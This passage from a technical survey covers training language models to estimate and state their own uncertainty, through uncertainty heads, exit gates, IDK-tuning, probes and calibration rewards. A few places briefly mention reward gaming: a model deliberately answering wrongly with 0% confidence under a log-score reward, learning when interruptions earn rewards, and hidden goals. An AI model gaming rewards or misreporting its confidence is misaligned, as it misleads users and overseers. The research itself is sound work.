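Uncertainty labels computed on data the model has already learned from make it look more accurate than it is. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) froze a robot-control model and then trained an uncertainty head to predict the size of its action errors. The head learned from the same demonstrations that had adapted the model to its tasks, with some of the examples in the model's context corrupted so that the head would also see misleading guidance. A language-model developer who repeats the corpus several times may need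 a similar remedy.

### What fresh labels cost

The uncertainty head itself can add very little to the training compute. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* that one extra head adds 9% to 22% to the training compute of a model with about 400 million parameters, and 19% to 45% for one with about 125 million. Most of that compute goes to another projection onto the vocabulary, which an uncertainty head doesn't need. In their larger model, a single output needs 1,024 weights, while a projection onto 32,000 tokens needs about 33 million. Giving the head its own transformer layer would add about 4% to the compute, and less in a deeper model.

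The labels can require far more compute than the head. The compute estimates in the table use the earlier rule of thumb. Those for sampled answers are based on an assumed rate of one question with a ten-token answer for every thousand tokens of pretraining text.

| Source of the label | Extra training compute |
|---|---|
| Next-token error | Almost none |
| One sampled answer per question | 0.3% |
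| 30 sampled answers per question | 10% |
| An existing model of the same size, run on every token | 33% |
| A second model of the same size, pretrained for the purpose | About 100% |

*LightMTP* (2026) reproduces a method in which a language model learns to predict the hidden states of another model that reads text backwards. Pretraining the second model roughly doubled the total compute. But a second model's outputs stay fixed while the first model trains, so they don't become outdated.

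Sampling is probably slower than the table suggests, because a model generates tokens one at a time and uses the hardware less efficiently than in training. Still, fresh labels look feasible if the developer samples only one answer per question. A single answer is a noisy label, but a proper scoring rule still rewards the true probability on average, and the head can average over many similar questions. The supply of questions is a tighter limit, since at one per thousand tokens, a run of 300 billion tokens needs 300 million questions with reference answers. A developer with far fewer could save them for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is low and the model changes more slowly, so each label stays accurate for longer.

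### Exit gates trained from the first step

Looped language models are the closest precedent for training an extra decision head at pretraining scale. A looped model passes its hidden states through the same stack of layers several times, instead of once as in an ordinary model, and its output head can make a prediction after any loop. Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, adds an exit gate that estimates after each loop whether to stop. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the smaller model's training budget as 7.7 trillion tokens. Few other examples exist. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) studies only Ouro and notes that a competing looped model, Nanbeige-4.2-3B, has no early exit.

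*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes the gate as a single linear output at every token position, mapped to a value between 0 and 1, which is also the simplest form of an uncertainty head. Suppose the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three of four loops. The chance of stopping after the first loop is 0.1, after the second 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and after the third 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. The remaining 0.18 goes to the last loop. With a threshold of 0.8, the model uses the prediction from the third loop, where the running total reaches 0.82. Ouro's released code runs all four loops before picking one, so the gate doesn't save any compute.

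During joint training, these probabilities also weight the language losses. If p(t) is the chance of stopping after loop t and L(t) is the next-token loss there, the objective is

L = Σ p(t)·L(t) + β·KL(p, prior)

The KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a fixed distribution over loops, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

Marchenko and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model of this kind from random parameters and found that the gate could fail almost immediately. It learned to stop after the first loop, the later loops stopped receiving gradient, and the model continued training as an ordinary transformer. They tried two values of β, with and without a learning-rate warm-up over the first 1,000 steps.

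| β | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Collapsed, and stayed so until the run ended at step 2,267 | Stopped after the first loop about 90% of the time for 500 steps, then recovered by about step 1,500 |
| 0.15 | Collapsed, then recovered within about 1,000 steps | Never came close to collapse |

The collapse wasn't visible in the language loss while it was happening. An uncertainty head wouldn't fail in quite this way, since its output doesn't decide which parts of the model get trained. But it could end up giving the average error rate as its estimate for every input, and that wouldn't be visible in the language loss either. A developer would need to track the spread and AUROC of the head's estimates throughout the run.

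### What an exit gate predicts

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes another stage of Ouro's training, after the joint one, that freezes the backbone and trains only the gate. The training signal is the benefit of running one more loop, so the gate learns whether more computation would improve the prediction rather than whether the prediction is wrong.

After "the coin came up", the best possible loss is 0.69 however many loops the model runs, so a good gate stops immediately, even though the model's guess will be wrong half the time. It should also stop early on a fact the model never learned, because extra loops can't supply it. On a long sum the model gets wrong after one loop and right after three, the gate should keep going. An ideal exit gate therefore responds only to errors that more computation can fix, and not to those that only outside information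 can fix, which are often the ones a user most needs to hear about.

Joint training may also have made some gates worse. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Some models had a gate that weighted the losses, as in Ouro. Others had fixed loss weights and no gate, and the researchers added a simple stopping rule after training, such as a threshold on the top answer's probability. In several settings, the simple rules were at least as accurate as the gates for a given number of loops. The researchers then froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The results suggested that the gates did worse mainly because of the hidden states that joint training had produced, and less because the gates were too simple. On six standard benchmarks, the gates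 in the released Ouro models were competitive with simple confidence rules but not consistently better.

Part of this problem is specific to exit gates, because an uncertainty head doesn't weight the language losses. But here too, a rule applied after training did as well as a head trained alongside the model. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) fitted a new gate to the frozen Ouro model to predict, one loop in advance, when the original gate would stop. The new gate matched the original closely, with about the same accuracy on the task, which also supports waiting until after pretraining to train the head.

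In a larger run of 1.48 trillion tokens, Marchenko and colleagues found that reinforcement learning pushed the exit gate towards stopping early when the reward's gradient reached the stopping probabilities. An uncertainty head could lose its calibration in a similar way during reinforcement learning, so blocking the reward's gradient at the head would be a sensible precaution.

### Letting the model learn first

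A developer can avoid the useless labels from the first training steps by adding the head later. *AdaMTP* (2026) does this with extra heads that predict several tokens ahead. It freezes a pretrained model while training the heads on its hidden states, then trains everything together on a weighted sum of the losses.

Freezing the backbone at first protects it from an untrained head, whose random weights would produce gradients that push hidden states in arbitrary directions. Starting a linear head's weights at zero offers similar protection, because the gradient that reaches the backbone is proportional to those weights and so grows only as the head learns.

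Waiting doesn't protect against a head that learns the wrong thing. Moon and colleagues split a 125-million-parameter model in half with a stop-gradient, so that the lower half learned only from its own auxiliary head. With next-token prediction as the auxiliary task, the full model's loss was 0.028 higher than with ordinary training. The gap grew to 0.154 when they added a contrastive task, in which the network had to pick out a passage's true continuation from among decoys. The lower half could succeed at this task by tracking each token's position and source document, which are of little use for predicting the next token. An uncertainty head could take a similar shortcut by tracking how difficult the topic is. The damage should be smaller in joint training, where the ordinary language loss still reaches every layer.

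### Adding an "I don't know" token

The closest experiment to the proposal is IDK-tuning, a form of continued pretraining. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabularies of several models and changed the pretraining loss to teach them when to predict it. This tests the proposal only indirectly, because it adds a token rather than a head and starts from models that had already finished pretraining.

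Ordinary training puts 100% of the target on the token that actually came next. IDK-tuning does the same when the model's top token is correct. When it is wrong, a share u of the target moves to the IDK token:

u = Π·(1 − p(correct)/p(top))

Here p(correct) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, p(top) is the highest probability it gave to any token, and Π is a cap, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose that after "the capital of Burkina Faso is", the model gives 0.5 to Bobo-Dioulasso and 0.3 to the correct answer, Ouagadougou (treating each name as one token). Then u = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3/0.5) = 0.2, and the target becomes 80% Ouagadougou and 20% IDK. If the model had given Ouagadougou only 0.05, the IDK share would be 45%. Computing the labels requires no human annotation or extra sampling, because the forward pass supplies both probabilities.

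With a cap of 0.5, the IDK token never gets a larger share of a single target than the correct token does, but it can still become the model's most likely prediction. Suppose the model can't tell a hundred obscure people apart, each born in a different town, and every target gives 55% to the right town and 45% to IDK. Averaged over the hundred people, each town gets 0.55% and IDK gets 45%, so the model learns to predict IDK for all of them.

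The factor u measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the model's top prediction, although Cohen and colleagues call it an uncertainty factor. If the model splits its probability evenly between two cities and one of them is correct, u is zero, even though the model is uncertain between them. If the model gives a wrong city 0.95 and the right one 0.01, u is 0.49, close to the cap. The loss therefore concentrates on confident mistakes, which is useful, but it also moves probability to IDK whenever an unpredictable text continues with one of the less likely tokens. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that many next-token predictions have no single right answer and suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names.

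### Keeping the token under control

When Cohen and colleagues simply replaced the ordinary loss with theirs, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK everywhere. The cap guards against this, as does a penalty of −log(1 − p(IDK)) that applies only when the model's top token is correct. The penalty is 0.11 if the model puts 10% on IDK and 0.69 if it puts 50%. In tests without the penalty, the model more often chose IDK for questions that the original model had answered correctly. Raising the cap helped the model catch more of the original model's mistakes but also caused a few more false alarms.

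The largest model was Mistral-7B, which Cohen and colleagues trained on about a billion tokens from The Pile, an open collection of text. They then asked it to complete factual sentences and counted IDK as declining to answer. Precision is the percentage of attempted answers that were right, and recall is the percentage of all questions the model got right.

The table gives precision and then recall. The probability-threshold method declines to answer when the probability of the original model's first token is below a tuned threshold. The sampling method draws several answers and declines to answer unless more than half of them agree in meaning.

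| Dataset | Original model | Probability threshold | Sampling | IDK-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 / 48.1 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 70.1 / 38.9 | 71.1 / 40.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 / 71.2 | 80.4 / 63.5 | 88.0 / 65.4 | 88.5 / 65.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 / 45.8 | 64.4 / 33.5 | 70.2 / 44.5 | 72.0 / 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 52.0 | 70.4 / 41.1 | 68.5 / 52.5 | 72.5 / 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 / 35.5 | 64.6 / 20.6 | 68.7 / 20.4 | 78.1 / 20.5 |

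Out of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the original model gets 520 right and 480 wrong. After IDK-tuning, it still gets 520 right but only about 197 wrong, and it declines to answer the rest. On PopQA, wrong answers fall from 645 to about 57, but right answers also fall, from 355 to 205. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of recall minor, which fits TriviaQA better than PopQA.

The comparison with the probability threshold is the most relevant to pretraining because it shows whether training added anything to what the model's output already revealed. On PopQA, the threshold has almost the same recall as IDK-tuning but leaves twice as many wrong answers, about 113 per 1,000 questions. New knowledge doesn't explain the gain, since Mistral-7B trained on the same text with the ordinary loss scored about the same as the original model.

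Sampling comes much closer to IDK-tuning on most of the datasets and requires no training, though it has to generate several answers to each question. Cohen and colleagues didn't fit a probe to the original model's hidden states. A probe might have reached the same precision, so the experiment can't show that the new loss added any information about the model's errors to the backbone.

### Side effects and small models

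The damage to other abilities was small. On three summarisation tasks, a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries fell from 17.5 to 17.2, from 14.1 to 14.0 and from 37.2 to 36.9. But Cohen and colleagues set the program to ignore the IDK token in this test because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text. The model could still write summaries, but the test did not examine how it could use the token in one.

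The IDK token takes probability away from words, so training a model to put 30% on it leaves 70% for everything else. An uncertainty head avoids this by giving its estimate separately at every token, and it doesn't interrupt the text. The IDK token has the advantage of already being part of what the model writes, and some of the effect of training with it even spread to ordinary words. When Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the tuned Mistral-7B's failures, 16% were completions such as "unknown" or "mystery".

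Cohen and colleagues also tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Recall rose steadily with model size, while precision rose only slightly. During training, the predictions of the 70- and 160-million-parameter models drifted towards equal probability for every token, and at the worst point the 160-million-parameter model got nothing right. Both models recovered only partly.

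These two models seem to have broken down because the new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and its gradients enormous. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a better starting value for the token would prevent this, so the breakdown isn't good evidence that small models can't learn to recognise their errors.

Cohen and colleagues give two reasons for starting from pretrained models. Training competitive models from scratch would have taken too much compute, and u is only informative if the model's probabilities are already meaningful. A model with random parameters is wrong almost everywhere, so the loss would push it towards IDK in almost every context from the first step. They leave training from scratch to future work and expect the loss to interact with how the model acquires new knowledge. A model that learns early to decline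 a type of question might have less incentive to learn the answers, much as DeVries and Taylor's image classifiers sometimes relied on hints.

### Making hidden states easier to read

Unlike the evidence above, an informal experiment from 2026 shows that an extra loss during training can put information into the hidden states that a probe couldn't find after ordinary training, though the information was of a simpler kind. Small transformers moved around a grid and received only the pattern of nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to work out their absolute position by keeping track over time. One was an ordinary next-token model. The others also learned to predict either several future tokens or their own next hidden state.

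The experimenter then froze each model and fitted a linear probe for its position. The probe's accuracy was about 0.71 for the ordinary model and 0.95 for the models that predicted ahead. A nonlinear probe still couldn't recover the position from the ordinary model, which suggests the information was missing, not just harder to extract. Making the models four times as large widened the gap. All the predict-ahead objectives worked about equally well, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on any particular design.

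A model's position in a grid is much more useful for predicting the future than the chance that the model is wrong. A network has to track its position to predict several moves ahead, but it can often predict text well without a separate record of its own reliability. A predict-ahead loss might therefore do nothing for error detection, while an uncertainty loss would directly train the network to keep that record. The experimenter also points out that the method gives a model no incentive to reveal hidden goals, and that the probe needs exact labels, which are available for a grid but not for most real text.

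### Training recognition before prevention

A separate 2026 proposal concerns the order in which a model should learn to monitor itself. It starts from the idea that recognising a mistake in a finished answer is easier than avoiding it. The model can recognise a mistake if it has information about the error that it can report, but to avoid one it needs that information before writing the mistake, and the information has to be strong enough to change the next token.

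The proposal therefore moves the moment of recognition gradually earlier:

1. The model finishes an answer and then, in a separate turn, reports any mistakes in it.
2. The model corrects mistakes before ending its turn.
3. The model interrupts itself partway through a mistake.
4. The model marks a risk before it begins the faulty passage.
5. The model avoids the mistake without any visible hesitation.

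Each stage supplies labels for the next. For example, reports on finished answers show where the mistakes are, and a developer can use them to build examples in which the model stops at those points. Every accurate correction earns a reward, and earlier ones earn slightly more, so a model that catches a mistake late still earns more than one that misses it.

Some evidence supports the starting point. In OpenAI's work on confessions, for example, models can report misbehaviour that they didn't avoid. But no one seems to have tested the full sequence, and its author admits that what a model learns from finished answers may not help it partway through one. One reason for doubt is that a model can often find a mistake in a finished answer just by checking the text, but it has no text to check when it is about to answer.

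In the proposed test, models would answer questions from an invented database, so that a program can locate the exact token where a false claim begins. The experimenter would measure how many tokens pass before the model reacts, and fit probes to the hidden states at earlier and earlier points. If the model reacts sooner but the probes don't detect the false claim any sooner, the model has probably just learned when interruptions tend to earn rewards.

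The scheme as written belongs in post-training because it needs a model that can already write and discuss answers. A developer could use the same ordering to train an uncertainty head during continued pretraining. The head would first learn to estimate uncertainty from complete answers, then from partial answers, and finally from the question alone. This order starts with the easiest judgments and leaves until last the estimate that is most useful for deciding whether to answer.

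### The missing direct test

As of 4 December 2026, no published pretraining run appears to have trained a language model together with a true uncertainty head. Researchers still tend to add new heads after pretraining, as in *Gaokerena* (2026). The method *Gaokerena* builds on also shows how a pretraining run might filter its labels. It excludes headings, function words and every other token outside a factual claim, so the head trains only where being right or wrong has a clear meaning.

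Compute requirements don't explain the gap, at least for small models. Moon and colleagues pretrained their larger model, with about 400 million parameters, on 7.5 billion tokens. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly a day on one current data-centre GPU. A developer could train one such model with the head's gradient and one without, then fit the same kind of probe to both.

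A negative result at that size would be hard to interpret. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) notes that multi-token prediction has been used in major pretraining runs but has had limited benefit for smaller models, and IDK-tuning also worked better in larger ones. A positive result would show that the head's gradient can add information about errors that is missing from ordinary pretraining. Testing whether that information survives post-training would require a model large enough to become a useful assistant.

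## Getting the estimate into what the model says

An uncertainty head can be accurate without affecting what the model writes, because its estimate and the model's text are separate outputs. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and the model writes, "The capital of Burkina Faso is Bobo-Dioulasso." Even if the head estimates a 70% chance that this answer is wrong, the sentence is worded as confidently as "The capital of France is Paris."

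### Evidence that the words and the hidden states disagree

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On questions where stated confidence was near chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, linear probes on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in a forecasting model. Probes recovered a well-calibrated confidence from the last token of the prompt onwards, but the model's stated probability was distorted.

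The mismatch also exists in base models, so post-training can't be its only cause. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often the base model Qwen2.5-7B answers a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it states. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the second up to 85%. But the probes' directions in hidden-state space were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular, so the two signals seem to overlap about as much as they would by chance. When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, the hidden states associated with high stated confidence pointed away from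 those associated with high accuracy.

The internal signal can be weak too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's hidden states just before it answered predicted its stated confidence much better than they predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC only 0.59). Even if the model had put its internal signal into words more accurately, users would have learned little more about its mistakes.

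A probe can also detect a problem without predicting its consequences. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Probes detected the altered context with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidence took only two values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable. The planted errors were visible in the text, so these results don't show that a probe would find a model's own mistakes as easily.

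Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied models' own mistakes. Four post-trained models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems step by step, and after each step they stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in 2,017 faulty solutions. Its answer exactly matched Theron's judgment in 28 of 30 checks.

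The models' average confidence in the first wrong step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence in the solution so far fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of these errors, and the other models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6%. Later steps are more likely to be wrong, so Theron also compared right and wrong steps at the same position. The AUROC for this comparison was between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is chance. Theron recorded only what the models stated, so their token probabilities or hidden states might still have reflected the errors.

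### Showing the number to the user

The simplest remedy is to leave the model unchanged and have the program that runs it print the head's estimate beside the answer. Beside the answer about Burkina Faso, the user would see "Estimated chance of error: 70%" and have a reason to check. Displaying the number can't make the model's answers worse or teach it to express uncertainty it doesn't have.

However, the sentence still gives Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital. If the user copies it into a report, the report won't include the warning. The model may also rely on the wrong answer later in the conversation, because the number was never in its context.

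The number is also useful only where the head works. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper on the calibration reward RLCR, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to the final layer of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 on the kind of question it had trained on but averaged 0.38 over six other datasets. Its AUROC was close to chance in both cases, at 0.55 and 0.53. A probe on a middle layer might have done better, but displaying this one's estimates would have given users almost no information about which answers to check.

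### Feeding the number back into the model

A program can instead put the estimate where the model will process it:

1. The model writes that the capital is Bobo-Dioulasso.
2. The head estimates a 70% chance of error.
3. The program adds "Confidence: 30%" to the text.
4. The model continues from there, and may correct itself to Ouagadougou or add a hedge.

A developer can train the model to use such a signal. Damani and colleagues describe 2022 work by Mielke and colleagues, who trained a model to write responses conditioned on a confidence estimate from an external probe. But Theron's models responded to the signal without special training.

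Theron cut off solutions just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. For comparison, Theron did the same after sound steps in correct solutions. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer. When the chance of error is above the value in the last column, a stated confidence of 10% helps more than it harms, compared with 95%.

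| Model | After a wrong step: 95% tag → 10% tag | After a sound step: 95% tag → 10% tag | Break-even chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |

The models can therefore respond usefully to a low tag, but they also respond to it when the step was sound. For Llama-3.1-8B, a low tag raises success by 10.2 points after a wrong step and lowers it by 13.0 points after a sound one. If the head correctly estimates a 70% chance of error, the tag raises expected success by 3.2 points (0.7 × 10.2 − 0.3 × 13.0). If the true chance is only 40%, the same tag lowers expected success by 3.7 points. The head must therefore be calibrated, because good ranking alone isn't enough to determine when the program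 should intervene.

Explicit instructions to act on low confidence increased both the benefit of low-confidence tags after wrong steps and their harm after sound steps in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They increased only the harm in Mistral-7B and only the benefit in Phi-4. When Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to re-examine its work whenever its confidence fell below 50%, a low tag raised its success rate from 16.6% to 32.5% after a wrong step but lowered it from 76.2% to 53.4% after a sound one. False alarms also accumulate, so a head that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm over five sound steps.

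Goel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used their probe to trigger corrections. Telling the model to recheck, or regenerating the previous step, spoiled correct solutions about as often as it repaired wrong ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling several continuations and keeping the one the probe rated least error-like repaired four solutions and spoiled none, but four is too few to show that the method is safe.

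The program can also change the model's hidden states so that the model states the estimate. Miao and Ungar averaged the hidden states for high stated confidence and subtracted the average for low stated confidence. Adding a multiple of this difference to the hidden states raises the confidence the model states, and subtracting it lowers that confidence. For the question about Burkina Faso, the program would take the probe's estimate of a 30% chance of being right and look up the multiple that makes the model state about 30%.

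On maths problems, this steering reduced calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to state its confidence in a separate pass, without solving the problem, because steering it while it solved the problem made its answers less accurate. Each reported number was an average over 50 samples. In effect, the model repeats the probe's estimate, so the calibration comes from the probe and not from any improvement in the model's own judgment.

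### Training the words to match accuracy

Training can teach the model to include a hedge in its answer, as in "I think it's Bobo-Dioulasso, but I'm only about 30% sure." The hedge then stays with the text when a user copies the answer, and no extra software has to run alongside the model. The risk is that training may reward the right number without making it depend on any internal estimate.

In RLCR, the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. The reward is

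R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering Bobo-Dioulasso with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and with 30% confidence −0.09. Answering Ouagadougou with 90% confidence earns 0.99. If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating q = p earns p² on average, which is the most any statement of confidence can earn for that answer. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

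Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with that reward, replacing the Brier term with the log score can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

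Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. The separate classifier is another 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the answers.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
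|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary RL, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

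RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more useful with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, the ordinary model's answer probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, and rescaling those probabilities might have removed most of their calibration error. RLCR's clearest advantage is on the other datasets, where its AUROC of 0.68 is higher than that of every alternative. Even there, its calibration error of 0.21 is large, and the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

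The HotpotQA result is also weaker evidence of self-monitoring than it looks. Each question needed two paragraphs, and Damani and colleagues removed neither, one, or both, each in a third of the data. A model could learn to lower its confidence whenever evidence was missing from the prompt, which is useful but depends on the visible difficulty of the question.

The written analysis of uncertainty helps, though less than the reward does. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Adding the analysis to the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. MIT EECS reports that classifiers, particularly small ones, were better at judging answers when they also received this analysis, so the analysis seems to contain some real information.

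Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, because 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)². Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Two groups have now obtained similar results from the same reward, which makes the basic finding more credible.

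### Signals other than a stated percentage

A confidence statement at the end comes too late to stop the model from building on a mistake, so Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. A right answer received a reward of 5.0 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer received −2.0 without it and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is 3.5p with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so the model should write the marker when p is below 57%. On the question about Burkina Faso, where p is 30%, the average reward is 1.05 with the marker and 0.10 without it.

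Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this probably has little to do with uncertainty. The model completed the required answer line 58.9% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Among completed answers, accuracy was about 30% before training and 28.5% afterwards, so the model may mostly have learned to finish in the right format.

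Zhang, Liu and Patras (2025), in *GrACE*, used a special confidence token, whose probability serves as the estimate. Their method combines a probe with something close to the joint loss proposed for pretraining:

1. The model answers questions with known answers, and a linear probe on its hidden states scores each response.
2. The program groups responses with similar scores and measures the accuracy of each group. If 30% of the group containing Bobo-Dioulasso is right, the target for that response is 0.3.
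3. The model learns to add the confidence token after its response and to give it a probability of 0.3. An ordinary language loss on the model's original responses helps preserve its other abilities.

On TriviaQA, using the confidence token instead of stated confidence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.115 to 0.059 and raised its AUROC from 0.700 to 0.810. The probability of the answer text already had an AUROC of 0.794, so the token improved calibration much more than ranking. With the older Llama2-7B on science questions, the token raised AUROC from 0.614 to 0.877. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in both cases.

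GrACE shows that a language model can learn to output its confidence while also training on an ordinary language loss, at least in fine-tuning. But this doesn't change the wording of the sentence about Burkina Faso, and software still has to show the confidence token's probability to the user.

### Training the words to match the internal estimate

Faithful calibration compares the model's words with its internal confidence, whereas RLCR compares them with the facts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores a response by averaging the gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and how confident the model is in it, then subtracting that average from 1. If two sentences both sound 90% certain but the model's confidence is 90% in one and 30% in the other, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Across a dataset, researchers group the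 scores by level of confidence. A result of 0.5 then means that wording and confidence are unrelated, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

Faithfulness and accuracy can require a model to state different levels of confidence. Suppose the model answers a question with "Bobo-Dioulasso" in nine of ten attempts, but answers of this kind are right 30% of the time. If internal confidence means how often the model gives the same answer, the model should claim 90% confidence to be faithful and 30% to be accurate.

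*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* uses this definition in a method called RLMF. The model writes several responses to a question and gives a confidence for each sentence. A program estimates the model's internal confidence from how consistently other samples support the sentence, then calculates what share of the stated numbers are close to it. The model also has to predict that share. RLMF rewards faithful responses, along with accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting. If a response is more faithful than average for its question, RLMF multiplies that part of its training signal by

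1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

If the actual share is 80%, a correct prediction gives a multiplier of 2, and a prediction of 30% gives 1.75. The table shows the average faithfulness score over ten datasets after training on 2,000 questions from PopQA, with accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 (31%) | 0.54 (55%) |
| Same rewards without the multiplier | 0.77 (40%) | 0.51 (59%) |
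| RLMF | 0.84 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |

After a second model turned the numbers into ordinary hedges, the faithfulness scores were 0.82 and 0.83. RLMF clearly brings the model's stated confidence closer to its consistency across samples, including on datasets outside its training data. It's less clear whether predicting its own faithfulness helped the model. Even poor predictions give a multiplier well above 1, so RLMF also puts more weight on faithfulness in general. The comparison in the table removes the multiplier entirely, so it can't separate the two effects.

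Consistency is also a questionable measure of what the model internally computes. Post-trained models often repeat the same false name, as in Huang and colleagues' resampling test, and a model that did this while expressing great confidence would count as faithful. Training can even raise the faithfulness score by making the answers more uniform, so that high stated confidence accurately describes the samples. The 30% would be more useful to a user who wants to know whether Bobo-Dioulasso is right.

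Training the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy has the opposite weakness, because the model may learn to state 30% confidence on questions about small countries without using any estimate for the particular answer.

If an uncertainty head predicts error well, training the model's stated confidence to match the head's estimate would make that confidence both faithful to something inside the model and roughly accurate. The head can also supply training targets for text without reference answers, which RLCR and GrACE can't use.

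This kind of training may be hard to get working. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a planned attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on the consistency of its answers failed. A modified version worked, but it was devised after that failure, so it is weaker evidence than success in the planned test would have been. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* proposes training a model to state its probe's estimate, but leaves open whether this would sharpen or degrade the signal the probe reads. A developer could at least keep the training targets fixed by computing them with a frozen copy of the model and its head.

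### Whether later training makes a pretraining head unnecessary

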